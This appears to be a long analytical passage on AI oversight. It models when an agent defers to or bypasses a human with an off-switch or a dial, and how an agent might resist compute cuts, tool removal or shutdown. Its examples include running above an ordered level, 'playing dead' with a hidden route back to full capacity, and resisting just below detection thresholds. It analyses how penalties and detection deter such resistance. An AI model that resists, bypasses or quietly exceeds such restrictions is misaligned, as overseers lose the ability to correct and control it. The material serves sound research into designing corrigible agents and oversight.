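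Intermediate levels are useful to the human when the first units of capacity do more good than the last. Suppose the value of capacity q is θq − ½q², where the human knows θ and the agent thinks θ is equally likely to be −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5.

| θ | Value at full capacity | Best level | Value at best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent acts alone, it uses the average θ of 0.5, sets its level at 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.125. If it defers to a human with an on-off switch, it gets 1 in the last case and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.333. If it defers to a human who sets q, the average is 0.375. Deferring therefore adds 0.208 when the human has only the switch and 0.25 when the human sets q, so the switch provides five-sixths of the benefit. The agent could also propose a level for the human to accept or refuse, but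 its best proposal would be full capacity, which again gives 0.333.

Theorem 1 has a counterpart for levels. If u(q, θ) is the value at level q, deferring to a rational, informed human is worth

Δ = E[max u(q, θ)] − max E[u(q, θ)]

where both maxima are over q. This can't be negative, because the human can always choose the level that the agent would have chosen. It is positive unless one level is best for every θ the agent considers possible. So the agent may have a reason to defer even if it knows that its plan is harmless.

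For example, suppose the agent learns that θ isn't −0.5. On its own, it would run at full capacity and expect 0.5. Deferring to a human with a switch also gives 0.5, so the agent has no reason to wait, but deferring to a human with a dial gives 0.5625.

This matters because agents can learn about people's wishes in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. An agent that keeps working under a partial restriction also has more time to learn than one shut down. It has reason to defer to a dial for longer than to a switch, but only until it knows θ.

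### An agent with finer control than its overseer

In the running example, an agent with compute share c produces 100√c. Suppose the human values this output at 100√c, but the work also slows down other systems and does harm of h · c. The human knows h, and the agent thinks it equally likely to be 50, 62.5 or 125.

| Harm h | Best share | Value at best share | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 0.40 |
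|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| 62.5 | 0.64 | 40 | 37.5 | 38 |
| 125 | 0.16 | 20 | −25 | 13 |
| Average | | 36.7 | 20.8 | 31.6 |

Without help, the agent does best by running at a level of about 0.40, which gives an expected value of 31.6. A human who can set the level raises this to 36.7, so the agent has a reason to defer. But the agent gains nothing by asking a human who can only veto its plan to run at 0.40, because the plan does more good than harm in all three cases and the human would never veto it.

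If the human can choose only between full capacity and shutdown, deference yields 29.2, which is less than the agent expects from acting on its own. An agent that can adjust its own level therefore has a reason to bypass an overseer who has only a switch, even if that overseer is rational and fully informed. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because its robot has a single action and no finer control than the human. The agent loses this reason if the overseer can choose from the same range of levels.

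### Obeying the level once it is set

The original game assumes that a robot that waits for the human's decision will then obey it. If the human can choose between levels, the agent might wait for an order and then run slightly above the level ordered.

If the human is rational and informed, the agent has nothing to gain from partial resistance. In the three-value example, the agent can infer from an order to run at 0.5 that θ is 0.5. Running at 0.6 would then reduce its payoff from 0.125 to 0.12.

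The result changes if the agent thinks its overseers are too cautious. Suppose it has learned that people for whom 0.5 is best usually order 0.4. An agent ordered to run at 0.4 would then run at 0.5 and gain 0.005 by the human's own standard. With a dial, any suspected bias gives the agent some reason to correct it, whereas with a switch the suspicion matters only if it is strong enough to reverse the decision. Even with a dial, the gain may be too small to justify resisting.

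### More settings and fallible people

Giving the human additional levels of intervention can't hurt if the human is rational and informed, because all the original options remain. The same argument applies when the human knows only part of what matters, provided that the human and the agent use the best joint plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use this reasoning to prove that letting the players send more messages can't lower the best payoff they can achieve.

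People who make mistakes can do worse with more settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, with a parameter β that is larger for people who err more. The formula can be extended to several settings by making the probability of choosing each one proportional to e^(value/β). In the three-value example, a fairly careful human with β = 0.1 gets 0.333 with an on-off switch and 0.354 if a middle setting at 0.5 is added. A less careful human with β = 0.25 gets 0.321 with the switch and only 0.297 with the middle setting added, because they sometimes choose the middle when they should choose on or off.

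This formula may exaggerate the danger, since it assigns some mistakes to every new setting, even a clearly labeled one. In both cases the agent still does much better by deferring than by acting alone, which yields 0.125. But a plain switch would be the better control for the less careful human.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues instead study a game where the human and an AI assistant each see part of the situation. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

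| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an assistant that shares the person's goals may take some actions without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

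A partial option helps here but doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose the person can also approve a limited run that produces half of any gain and a fifth of any loss. A person with version 1.0 who doesn't know the code type would choose the limited run, because it is worth 0.25 on average. This raises the payoff from always asking to 1.125, still below 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human has all the assistant's relevant information, there is a best plan in which the assistant always defers, and that if the assistant has all the human's relevant information, there is a best plan in which it never defers. They also prove that giving either side better information can't lower the best payoff. These results assume shared goals, no penalty for asking questions, a single decision and rules that both players know.

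Between the two extremes, giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks about only one type of code. An operator who judged safety by how often the assistant asks would therefore mistake this improvement for a decline.

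Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't take into account what the assistant's question reveals. Giving that human better information can lower the payoff.

### A question as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies what happens when people ignore the information in a question. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. She therefore values the plan at 49 and would let it go ahead.

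Asking lowers the robot and operator's shared payoff by 100 points. If the operator ignores that the robot asked, asking achieves nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the load falls. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the robot.

The robot is also unsure how much the operator minds an accident. Tong's Corollary 1 assumes two kinds of operator, two conditions of the shelf and independent beliefs about them. Only one combination makes the plan harmful, and the harm avoided must exceed the costs of asking and overseeing. If both sides understand what a question means, the robot should ask about a hazardous plan whenever the probability that the operator is of the kind that would be harmed exceeds

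cost of asking ÷ (harm avoided − cost of overseeing)

In the example this is 100/840, or about 0.12. The operator's initial estimate of the hazard doesn't affect the threshold. But if she ignores what the question reveals, the robot asks only when she already puts the chance of a hazard above 34 per cent.

This corollary covers only a choice between accepting the plan and stopping it. Tong's Proposition 1 allows any set of corrections and finds the best protocol by comparing every combination of when the robot asks and which operators oversee. He doesn't prove a ranking between partial corrections and an off-switch, but his formula implies that if the operator understands what a question means, adding a correction can't lower the best joint payoff, because she can decline to use it.

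If she infers nothing from the robot's question, giving her another way to correct the robot can help or harm. Suppose she can also order it to work at half speed, which is worth 300 if the shelf is sound and −300 if it isn't. With her estimate of 30 per cent, half speed looks best to her at 120. The robot then has a reason to ask, and the accident does 300 points of harm instead of 840. But if she puts the chance of a hazard at 40 per cent, the full plan looks worth −78, so with only an off-switch she would turn the robot off. Half speed looks worth 60 because she still underestimates the danger, so she chooses it and suffers a loss of 300 that switching off would have prevented.

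Tong also examines repeated rounds, in which an off order cancels one proposal and the robot makes another in the next round. An operator who watches a risky plan fail will raise her estimate of the hazard. On average, she needs at least L/η observations before she is ready to intervene, where L is how far her estimate must move in log-odds and η is the average information in each outcome. This bound assumes that every outcome possible with a bad shelf is also possible with a sound one.

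The robot could instead keep asking until she learns what its questions mean. If she responds one round late, the new threshold is the earlier one divided by γ, the weight on the next round. When the probability that she would be harmed exceeds this new threshold, always asking about a hazard is better than never asking. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13.

In repeated work, partial restrictions have an advantage over cancelling a plan, because a plan carried out at half speed still produces an outcome to learn from. However, a milder failure may also be less informative.

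### Corrections other than shutdown

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the choice of intervention. At each step, a trained system proposes an action. An AI player chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and at the same time a human player chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human's side can keep the proposed action, replace it, or shut the system down. Shutdown is thus a special case, and an order to do the same work with less compute would be one kind of replacement.

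Under Theorem 1 of *The Oversight Game*, if an AI benefits from no longer asking the human in some situation, the change can't harm the human, provided two assumptions hold. First, whenever either player changes its own policy, its gain must equal the change in a single function common to both. Second, apart from that function, the human must not lose anything by being asked less often. Both assumptions hold if the players share a reward, but the theorem is then trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. In a looser version, each player's reward at each step may differ from a shared one by up to κ, and the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 400.

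Their second theorem assumes a shared reward that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions. If at least one pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight on its own without giving up safety.

The third theorem matters most for partial restrictions. If each correction is safe and lowers the value of the original task by at most ε, compared with letting the system carry on as trained, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). Overman and Bayati note that the bound covers shutdown only when shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

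In the running example with γ = 0.9, an agent that always has full compute produces a total of 1,000. Cutting compute to 0.64 for one period loses 20, so any number of such cuts loses at most 200. Permanent shutdown at the start loses all 1,000, and the formula then gives a bound of 10,000, which is useless because the agent can't lose more than 1,000. This guarantee is therefore a reason to prefer mild corrections, as long as they make the action safe.

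Overman and Bayati tested the model in a small grid world with lava on the routes a system had learned. The overseer didn't know the best way to the goal and could only choose at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. After training, the pair reached the goal without entering the lava, and each player's rate of intervention fell from about 50 to 28 per cent. So a crude correction can be enough if the overseer can recognise danger.

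In a second test, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On average, the AI player asked the human player in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. This shows that training can produce selective deference when the rewards clearly separate risky from safe situations, but not how real overseers would behave.

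### Deferring on some actions and not others

Selective deference saves people's time, and in the file-deletion game it also produces better results. But it leaves the agent to judge which actions need a decision from someone else. The human in *The Oversight Game* can't intervene unless the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study why an agent would defer voluntarily.

The off-switch theorems assume that the robot has the right probabilities for what the human wants, given the evidence. Carey objects that an agent with mistaken beliefs may see no reason to defer. The sign error in Carey's games, for instance, makes the system rate a harmful action as good whatever the human's values are. The system still learns something about those values from a shutdown order, but nothing that would change its choice, so it carries on.

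The objection applies equally when the human can set a level, because having that option does not correct the agent's mistaken belief. In the three-value example, suppose the agent is wrongly certain that θ is 1.5. It expects 1 from running at full capacity and at most 1 from deferring, so any chance of human error makes it bypass the human. In fact, running at full capacity yields an average of 0, while deferring to someone who sets the level yields 0.375.

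Testing the agent's beliefs might help, but Carey shows how a test can fail. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a system should obey for a trial period and then check whether its model predicts the orders it received. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey imagines a system that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time. Similarly, an agent that records every level below full capacity as "reduced" could correctly predict each order to cut capacity and still run at 0.64 when its operator had ordered 0.16.

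Carey prefers to safeguard a system with a small, separately verified piece of software that can override the rest of it, along with some incentive for the system to keep that software. The corresponding design for partial restrictions would separate decisions about particular actions from orders that set the restriction level. A programming agent might correct a spelling mistake on its own and ask before deleting customer records, while a separate limiter enforced its compute share whether or not the agent agreed with the order. The agent's uncertainty would help it decide when to ask, but the limit would hold even if that uncertainty were poorly judged.

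## Measuring what a partial restriction costs an agent

The running example assumes that a cut to 0.64 takes 20 points from the agent. With a real agent, operators would have to determine that figure, and they could measure at least four different things.

| Measure | Formula | Cut to 0.64 | Cut to 0.16 | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own loss | V(1) − V(c) | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Average loss over many goals | Mean of V_g(1) − V_g(c) over goals g | 18.7 | 81.3 | 100 |
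| Shadow price of compute | dV/dc = 50/√c | 62.5 | 125 | No finite value |
| Most the agent would pay to make the restriction less likely by 0.2 | 0.2 × [V(1) − V(c)] | 4 | 12 | 20 |

The agent's own loss, which the earlier examples use, depends on the task and the time left. If each period's work is separate, the loss grows with every period the cut lasts. If the agent has to finish a job by a deadline, having more time left can remove the loss. Suppose a job needs two periods of full compute and is worth 100 points, but only if finished. With four periods left, an agent cut to 0.64 of full compute gets the equivalent of 2.56 full periods, so it finishes the job and loses nothing. With three periods left, it gets only 1.92, so it can't finish and loses all 100 points.

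### Averaging over possible goals

An operator who doesn't know an agent's goal can average the loss over goals it might have. The power measure of Turner and colleagues, described earlier in words, is an average of this kind:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. If a restriction is permanent and each goal yields the same value every period, the discounting cancels and POWER equals the average of that value over goals.

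Suppose the agent's goal is equally likely to be the square-root task, a task whose value is proportional to compute, or a task that needs half the full compute and gains nothing from more. A cut to 0.64 of full compute lowers the value of these tasks by 20, 36 and 0 points, an average of 18.7. A cut to 0.16 lowers it by 60, 84 and 100 points, an average of 81.3. In both cases, an agent with any one of these goals would lose an amount different from the average.

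The result also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that under some distributions of goals, shutdown is the state with the most power. A mean can also hide what most agents would prefer. Suppose each agent has one goal, and removing a browser loses 100 points for one agent in ten and nothing for the rest, while a small compute cut loses 5 points for every agent. Removing the browser causes the larger average loss, 10 points against 5, but nine agents in ten would prefer it to the compute cut. Turner and colleagues construct a similar environment, where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

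*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) counts goals instead of averaging values. In the earlier example with two rooms and a shutdown state, it raises the share of reshuffled rewards that favour avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three-quarters. This share doesn't measure how much an agent with any of those goals would lose by being shut down.

If an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, then by one theorem their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 100 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1 point. In that case, a restriction that the agent can reliably undo in one step takes away almost no POWER. The theorem doesn't cover shutdown or a restriction that only operators can lift.

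Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a similar calculation to discourage side effects. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where Q_i is the best value for goal i after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. One version of the method divides this by the total value available after doing nothing. An operator could apply the same formula to a restriction. For the three tasks above, a cut to 0.64 removes 56 points out of 300, or 18.7 per cent.

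In one of their grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious. They take this as evidence that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, a short list of test tasks might roughly show how severe a restriction is. However, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the method requires the optimal value function for every auxiliary goal, which would be hard to compute for a large agent.

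The timing of the measurement also matters. In one example from *Conservative Agency*, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Comparing "disable now" with "do nothing now" gives a difference of 1, because an agent that does nothing can still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing "disable now" with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in the paper's experiments. Likewise, an operator who measures the loss from a compute cut while the agent can still escape the cut will underestimate the loss.

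### The shadow price of a budget

A constrained decision process adds a budget to the usual model, so the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected use of a resource within a limit. One way to solve the problem is to replace the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit used. In the running example, the agent then maximises 100√c − λc and chooses c = (50/λ)². It chooses 0.64 when λ is 62.5 and 0.16 when λ is 125.

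The *shadow price* is the price that leads the agent to choose exactly its limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the rate at which the best achievable value improves as the limit loosens. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the idea to an AI agent that searches a network of facts, with separate prices for tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), interaction steps and the size of the network it explores.

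In the running example the shadow price is 50/√c, which is 50 at full compute and 125 at c = 0.16. One more percentage point of compute is worth about 0.5 points to an unrestricted agent and 1.25 to an agent restricted to c = 0.16. The tighter the restriction, the more an agent gains by running slightly over the limit.

The shadow price is a poor estimate of the loss from a large cut. Multiplying the shadow price at full compute by the size of the cut gives a loss of 18 points for a cut to 0.64, close to the true 20, but only 50 for shutdown, where the true loss is 100. The shadow price is also zero when the agent has capacity to spare. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) makes this point about budgets larger than even the most expensive policy would spend.

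The agent's loss and the shadow price also depend on whether the limit is an average or a hard cap. Suppose the limit is 0.25 for the task that needs half the full compute. If the limit applies to the average, the agent can run at 0.5 in half the periods and stop in the others, for an average of 50 points. Raising the limit slightly allows a few more working periods, so the shadow price is 200. If the agent can never exceed 0.25, it produces nothing. Raising the limit slightly wouldn't help, so the shadow price is zero even though the agent has lost all 100 points.

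*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves in general that the best value under an average budget is a concave function of that budget, so each extra unit adds no more than the one before. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which concerns systems that are penalized for acquiring extra information, shows that a hard budget can never do better than an average one and may do worse. Hard budgets can therefore produce sudden steps in the loss that average budgets smooth out.

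### What the agent would pay

An agent that maximises expected value and can make a restriction less likely by Δp will give up at most Δp times its own loss from the restriction to do so. It resists if some available method uses up less value than that. Of the four measures, this maximum most directly predicts whether a particular agent will resist, because it reflects how the agent makes decisions as well as what it stands to lose.

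Two agents with the same loss can differ widely in how much they would give up to make a restriction less likely. An ordinary agent would give up as much as 4 points to reduce the probability of a cut to 0.64 by 0.2. An agent with an exact compensating term, or one that is neutral between restriction levels, would give up nothing. An agent that wrongly expects the cut to take 40 points would give up as much as 8.

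The agent's own loss from a restriction is still the most it would give up to avoid that restriction, provided that it estimates the loss correctly and cares only about its objective. The shadow price similarly bounds what it would give up to exceed a limit by a small amount. The average loss over many goals might help an operator choose a default restriction for agents whose goals are unknown, but it can't be used to predict what any one of them will do.

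Operators would probably measure an agent in a test environment and rely on the result elsewhere. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines when an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. The paper proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless the policy "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave.

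That exception is a greater worry with partial restrictions, because an agent at 0.16 with a hidden way back to full capacity may look just like one without it. The theorem also requires a known reward function. Language models may not have one that anyone can write down, so for them Gunter and colleagues instead limit how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs change.

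### Removing a tool

Losing a tool can have no effect on an agent's performance or make it fail entirely, depending on whether it has another way to do the job. In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) tested this on 25 tasks that involve finding and fixing software faults. The agents could consult system logs, developers' discussions and a list of tickets.

| Tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
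|---|---|---|
| Logs, discussions and tickets | 8 of 25 solved | 9 of 25 solved |
| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None of the three | 6 | 5 |

The sample is small, and the authors work for a company that builds AI tools, but their repeated runs gave consistent results. How often an agent used a tool was a poor guide to how useful the tool was. GPT-5.3-Codex consulted the discussions 49 times, and a second model judged only 7 of those calls useful.

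A weather agent in *Zephyrus* (2025) got none of the forecasting tasks right without its forecasting tool. But when the researchers removed its climate simulator, its scores on easy and medium tasks rose very slightly, apparently because it had sometimes used the simulator for short-term forecasts. In *MADE* (2026), an agent searching for new materials did better without a tool that scored candidates.

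Losing an option can't help an agent that always follows its best plan, so these gains suggest that the agents were using their tools badly. They also suggest that a measured change in performance reflects both the tool's value and how well the agent plans.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with limits on the number of tool calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a search tool and a page-reading tool to answer BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions. It answered 12.6 per cent correctly when allowed 100 calls per tool, 10.5 per cent when allowed 30, and 10.3 per cent when allowed 10. The tenfold cut had little effect partly because the agent made only about 14 searches per question even when allowed 100.

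The researchers then added a running count of calls used and remaining. Accuracy rose to 14.6 per cent with 100 calls and to 12.8 per cent with 10. An operator who cut the budget from 100 to 10 and added the counter at the same time would have measured no loss. These differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but they suggest that a loss measured before an agent has learned to plan around a limit may not last.

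Training can also reduce dependence on tools. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a method for teaching models when a tool call is worthwhile. Without tools, the trained models did about as well as the originals on standard tests, and their scores on school mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points.

### Measured curves for tokens and time

Several groups have plotted model performance against the size of the token budget. These curves don't show how much a model values its budget, because a model that solves fewer problems with fewer tokens may have no tendency to resist the cut. They are still useful for checking whether real losses resemble the smooth square root in the running example.

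*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports what 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 gained from inference compute budgets larger than the usual ones. The table shows those gains in reverse, as losses from cutting the larger budgets to the usual size. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

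| Benchmark | Cut in token budget | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million to 16 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 10 million to 7.3 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million to 1 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million to 64,000 | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million to 16,000 | 0.3 |

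The TerminalBench figure is a time limit of 3.3 hours converted into tokens. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, models scored almost as well when their token budget fell by a factor of more than 600. Limiting attempts can still matter there, since counting only a model's first answer instead of its best one lowered the score by about 14 points in a separate pass-or-fail analysis of the same benchmark.

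On a single pass-or-fail task, an agent's success drops abruptly once the token budget is too small for it to reach the answer. That threshold differs between tasks, so the average success rate over many tasks falls gradually as the budget shrinks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete a simulated network attack called The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. Across the institute's shorter cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the budget, and models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more.

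AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The loss from tightening it will probably be curved for an agent with many small jobs and stepped for an agent with one long project.

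Where the loss is curved, it can be steeper at low budgets than the square root in the running example. In a separate study that simulated attacks and gave credit for partial progress, AISI found that performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget. On such a curve, each tenfold cut in the budget lowers performance by the same amount, and the shadow price is proportional to 1/c. At c = 0.16, one more unit of compute is worth 6.25 times as much as at full capacity, compared with 2.5 times in the running example.

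The evidence on where these curves flatten is mixed. AISI saw no plateau in the simulated attacks up to 100 million tokens. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per software task and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau for models from every release period it covers. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr of METR writes that METR doesn't yet know where the limits are and that some tasks benefit much more from extra tokens than others.

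Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers draw the curves. METR and McFadyen et al. both let a model run with a large budget and count it as failing at every budget smaller than what it had used when it succeeded. This simulates an unexpected interruption. A model that knew about a smaller budget from the start might plan differently and lose less performance.

The curves also differ between models. AISI estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at cybersecurity tasks 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, cutting the token budget from 50 million to 2.5 million reduced that length from about 4 hours to 40 minutes. For the strongest models in the study, it fell from about 14 hours to 2. An operator who relied on the older model's curve would underestimate how much work the newer model loses.

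## When a little resistance pays

An agent would give up no more to avoid a restriction than it would lose under it. The examples so far have mostly treated resistance as a single act that requires giving up a fixed amount, but an agent under a partial restriction can often choose how hard to resist. The model below includes that choice. It is a short derivation, not a published result.

### The cost of the first unit

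Let e be the amount of resistance, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for complete escape. Resisting recovers a share e of the agent's own loss L and uses up me + 100e² points of value, so the net gain is

eL − me − 100e²

Here m is the agent's loss per unit when resistance begins, and the squared term makes the loss from each further unit larger. An extra unit of resistance gains the agent L and loses it m + 200e. The agent does best where these are equal, at e = (L − m)/200, or at zero if L is below m.

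| Restriction | Loss L | Best e if m = 0 | Net gain | Best e if m = 30 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 0.64 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut to 0.16 | 60 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Shutdown | 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.35 | 12.25 |

With m = 0, an agent ordered to run at a compute share of 0.16 produces 58 points instead of 40, recovering 18 of the 60 it lost. Producing 58 requires an effective compute share of about 0.34. For shutdown, e = 0.5 can represent an even chance of staying on.

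When m = 0, the agent resists every restriction, even though complete resistance would use up 100 points. If it could only resist completely or not at all, it would accept both cuts and be indifferent about shutdown. A test that offers only this all-or-nothing choice could therefore detect no resistance in an agent that would resist every restriction a little if it could.

In general, the agent leaves a restriction alone when the first unit of resistance uses up at least L, provided that later units use up no less. The total used up by complete resistance doesn't matter. If resisting used up 500e², complete resistance would take 500 points, compared with 130 when m = 30, but the agent would still resist a cut to 0.64 at e = 0.02. When m = 30, it doesn't resist that cut at all.

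The preparation that resistance requires can also keep an agent from resisting at all. If m = 0 and any resistance first uses up 2 points in preparation, the agent accepts the cut to 0.64, because it could gain only 1 point by resisting. It resists the cut to 0.16 as much as before. An agent that is neutral between levels won't resist if doing so uses up any points at all.

### Detection and penalties

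Operators can make the first unit of resistance less worthwhile to the agent by detecting resistance and penalising it. How well this works depends on how fast the chance of detection rises as resistance increases from zero. Suppose operators detect resistance e with probability e and impose a penalty worth 20 points. The expected penalty is 20e, which has the same effect as m = 20 and stops the agent from resisting a cut to 0.64.

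But a slight overrun can be mistaken for a slow rollout, so the chance of detection may be closer to e². In that case, a 20-point penalty lowers resistance to the same cut only from 0.1 to about 0.08. A 900-point penalty lowers it to 0.01, and no finite penalty brings it to zero. Operators who want full compliance may therefore gain more by improving the meter than by raising the penalty.

Penalties also affect how far an agent goes once it has decided to resist. The economist George Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, called this effect marginal deterrence and argued that both the penalty and the chance of punishment should rise with the seriousness of the offence. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the law gives someone who has committed the assault no reason not to go on to murder. In another of Stigler's examples, a thief who will lose a hand for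 a trivial theft might as well take $5,000.

The same thing can happen in the resistance model. Suppose m = 0 and half of the 100e² is the agent's own effort, while the other half is a penalty that rises with e. Operators replace that penalty with a flat 10 points for any resistance, which they always detect. The agent then accepts a cut to 0.64, but its resistance to a cut to 0.16 doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and its resistance to shutdown doubles from 0.5 to 1. The flat penalty stops the mildest resistance but increases the rest, because it is the same however hard the agent resists. A flat penalty of more than 50 points would deter resistance in all three cases, provided that the agent can avoid it by complying.

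A penalty is also less useful if successful resistance lets the agent escape it. Suppose the agent bears the whole 100e² itself and avoids a flat penalty F with probability e. The agent's best level of resistance to shutdown is then (100 + F)/200. Raising F from zero to 50 raises resistance from 0.5 to 0.75, and a penalty of 100 leads to complete resistance. No value of F makes compliance strictly better for the agent. A penalty above about 13.5 points, however, deters resistance to a cut to 0.16.

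Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study offenders who choose how much of a harmful activity to carry out. They conclude that the law should permit some range of very minor acts. An operator might likewise ignore resistance below 0.05, since small overruns often have innocent causes. The agent would then resist up to that limit, which recovers 1 point under a cut to 0.64 and 5 points under shutdown. The penalty would have to rise quickly just above 0.05 to keep the agent from resisting more.

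### Ranking obedience above the task

Penalties have to increase with L, which varies from task to task. The main alternative is to rank obedience so far above the task that no gain on the task could justify disobeying.

Nayebi proposes such a ranking to avoid his impossibility result, in which an agent with a single reward function has reasons to resist being switched off and to tamper with its reward. The reason to resist also applies to capacity levels, because an agent that cares only about V(c) prefers full capacity to any level at which it has a positive loss.

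His design scores the agent on waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Waiting earns +1, while acting without approval or switching itself off earns −1. The impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The agent multiplies the five scores by weights α₁ to α₅, in descending order, and adds them up. The weights must satisfy

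α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

where B is the largest possible task score and c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. Nayebi proves that in one round of the off-switch game, the agent's best policy is then to wait for the human, tell the truth and minimise its impact, and to pursue the task only within those limits. The proof doesn't require the human to choose well. The agent can therefore be fully obedient and still do harm, if a careless human approves a bad plan.

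The weighted total is still a single number, so the gaps between the weights don't seem to be enough for the design to escape Nayebi's impossibility result, although he argues that they are. An agent that could replace its total with a large enough constant would gain by doing so, whatever the weights were. The theorems avoid this by assuming that every score stays within fixed bounds.

Small violations are harder to handle. If B is 100, the task has a weight of 1, and the smallest impact penalty is 0.01, then α₄ must be above 20,000 and α₁ must be above 30,100. If the smallest penalty is 0.0001, α₄ must be above 2 million. If impact can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

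Nayebi's two remedies are to round each impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step or to ignore impact below a margin. Rounding up penalizes even a trace of impact as a full step, but further impact within the same step adds no penalty, which is the same weakness a flat penalty has. With a margin, the agent can cause impact right up to the margin without penalty.

Such large weights are needed only if a tiny violation could swing the task score from −100 to 100. In the resistance model, a little resistance recovers only a little value, so a penalty of 100 points per unit of e is enough to stop the agent from resisting any restriction in the running example, including shutdown.

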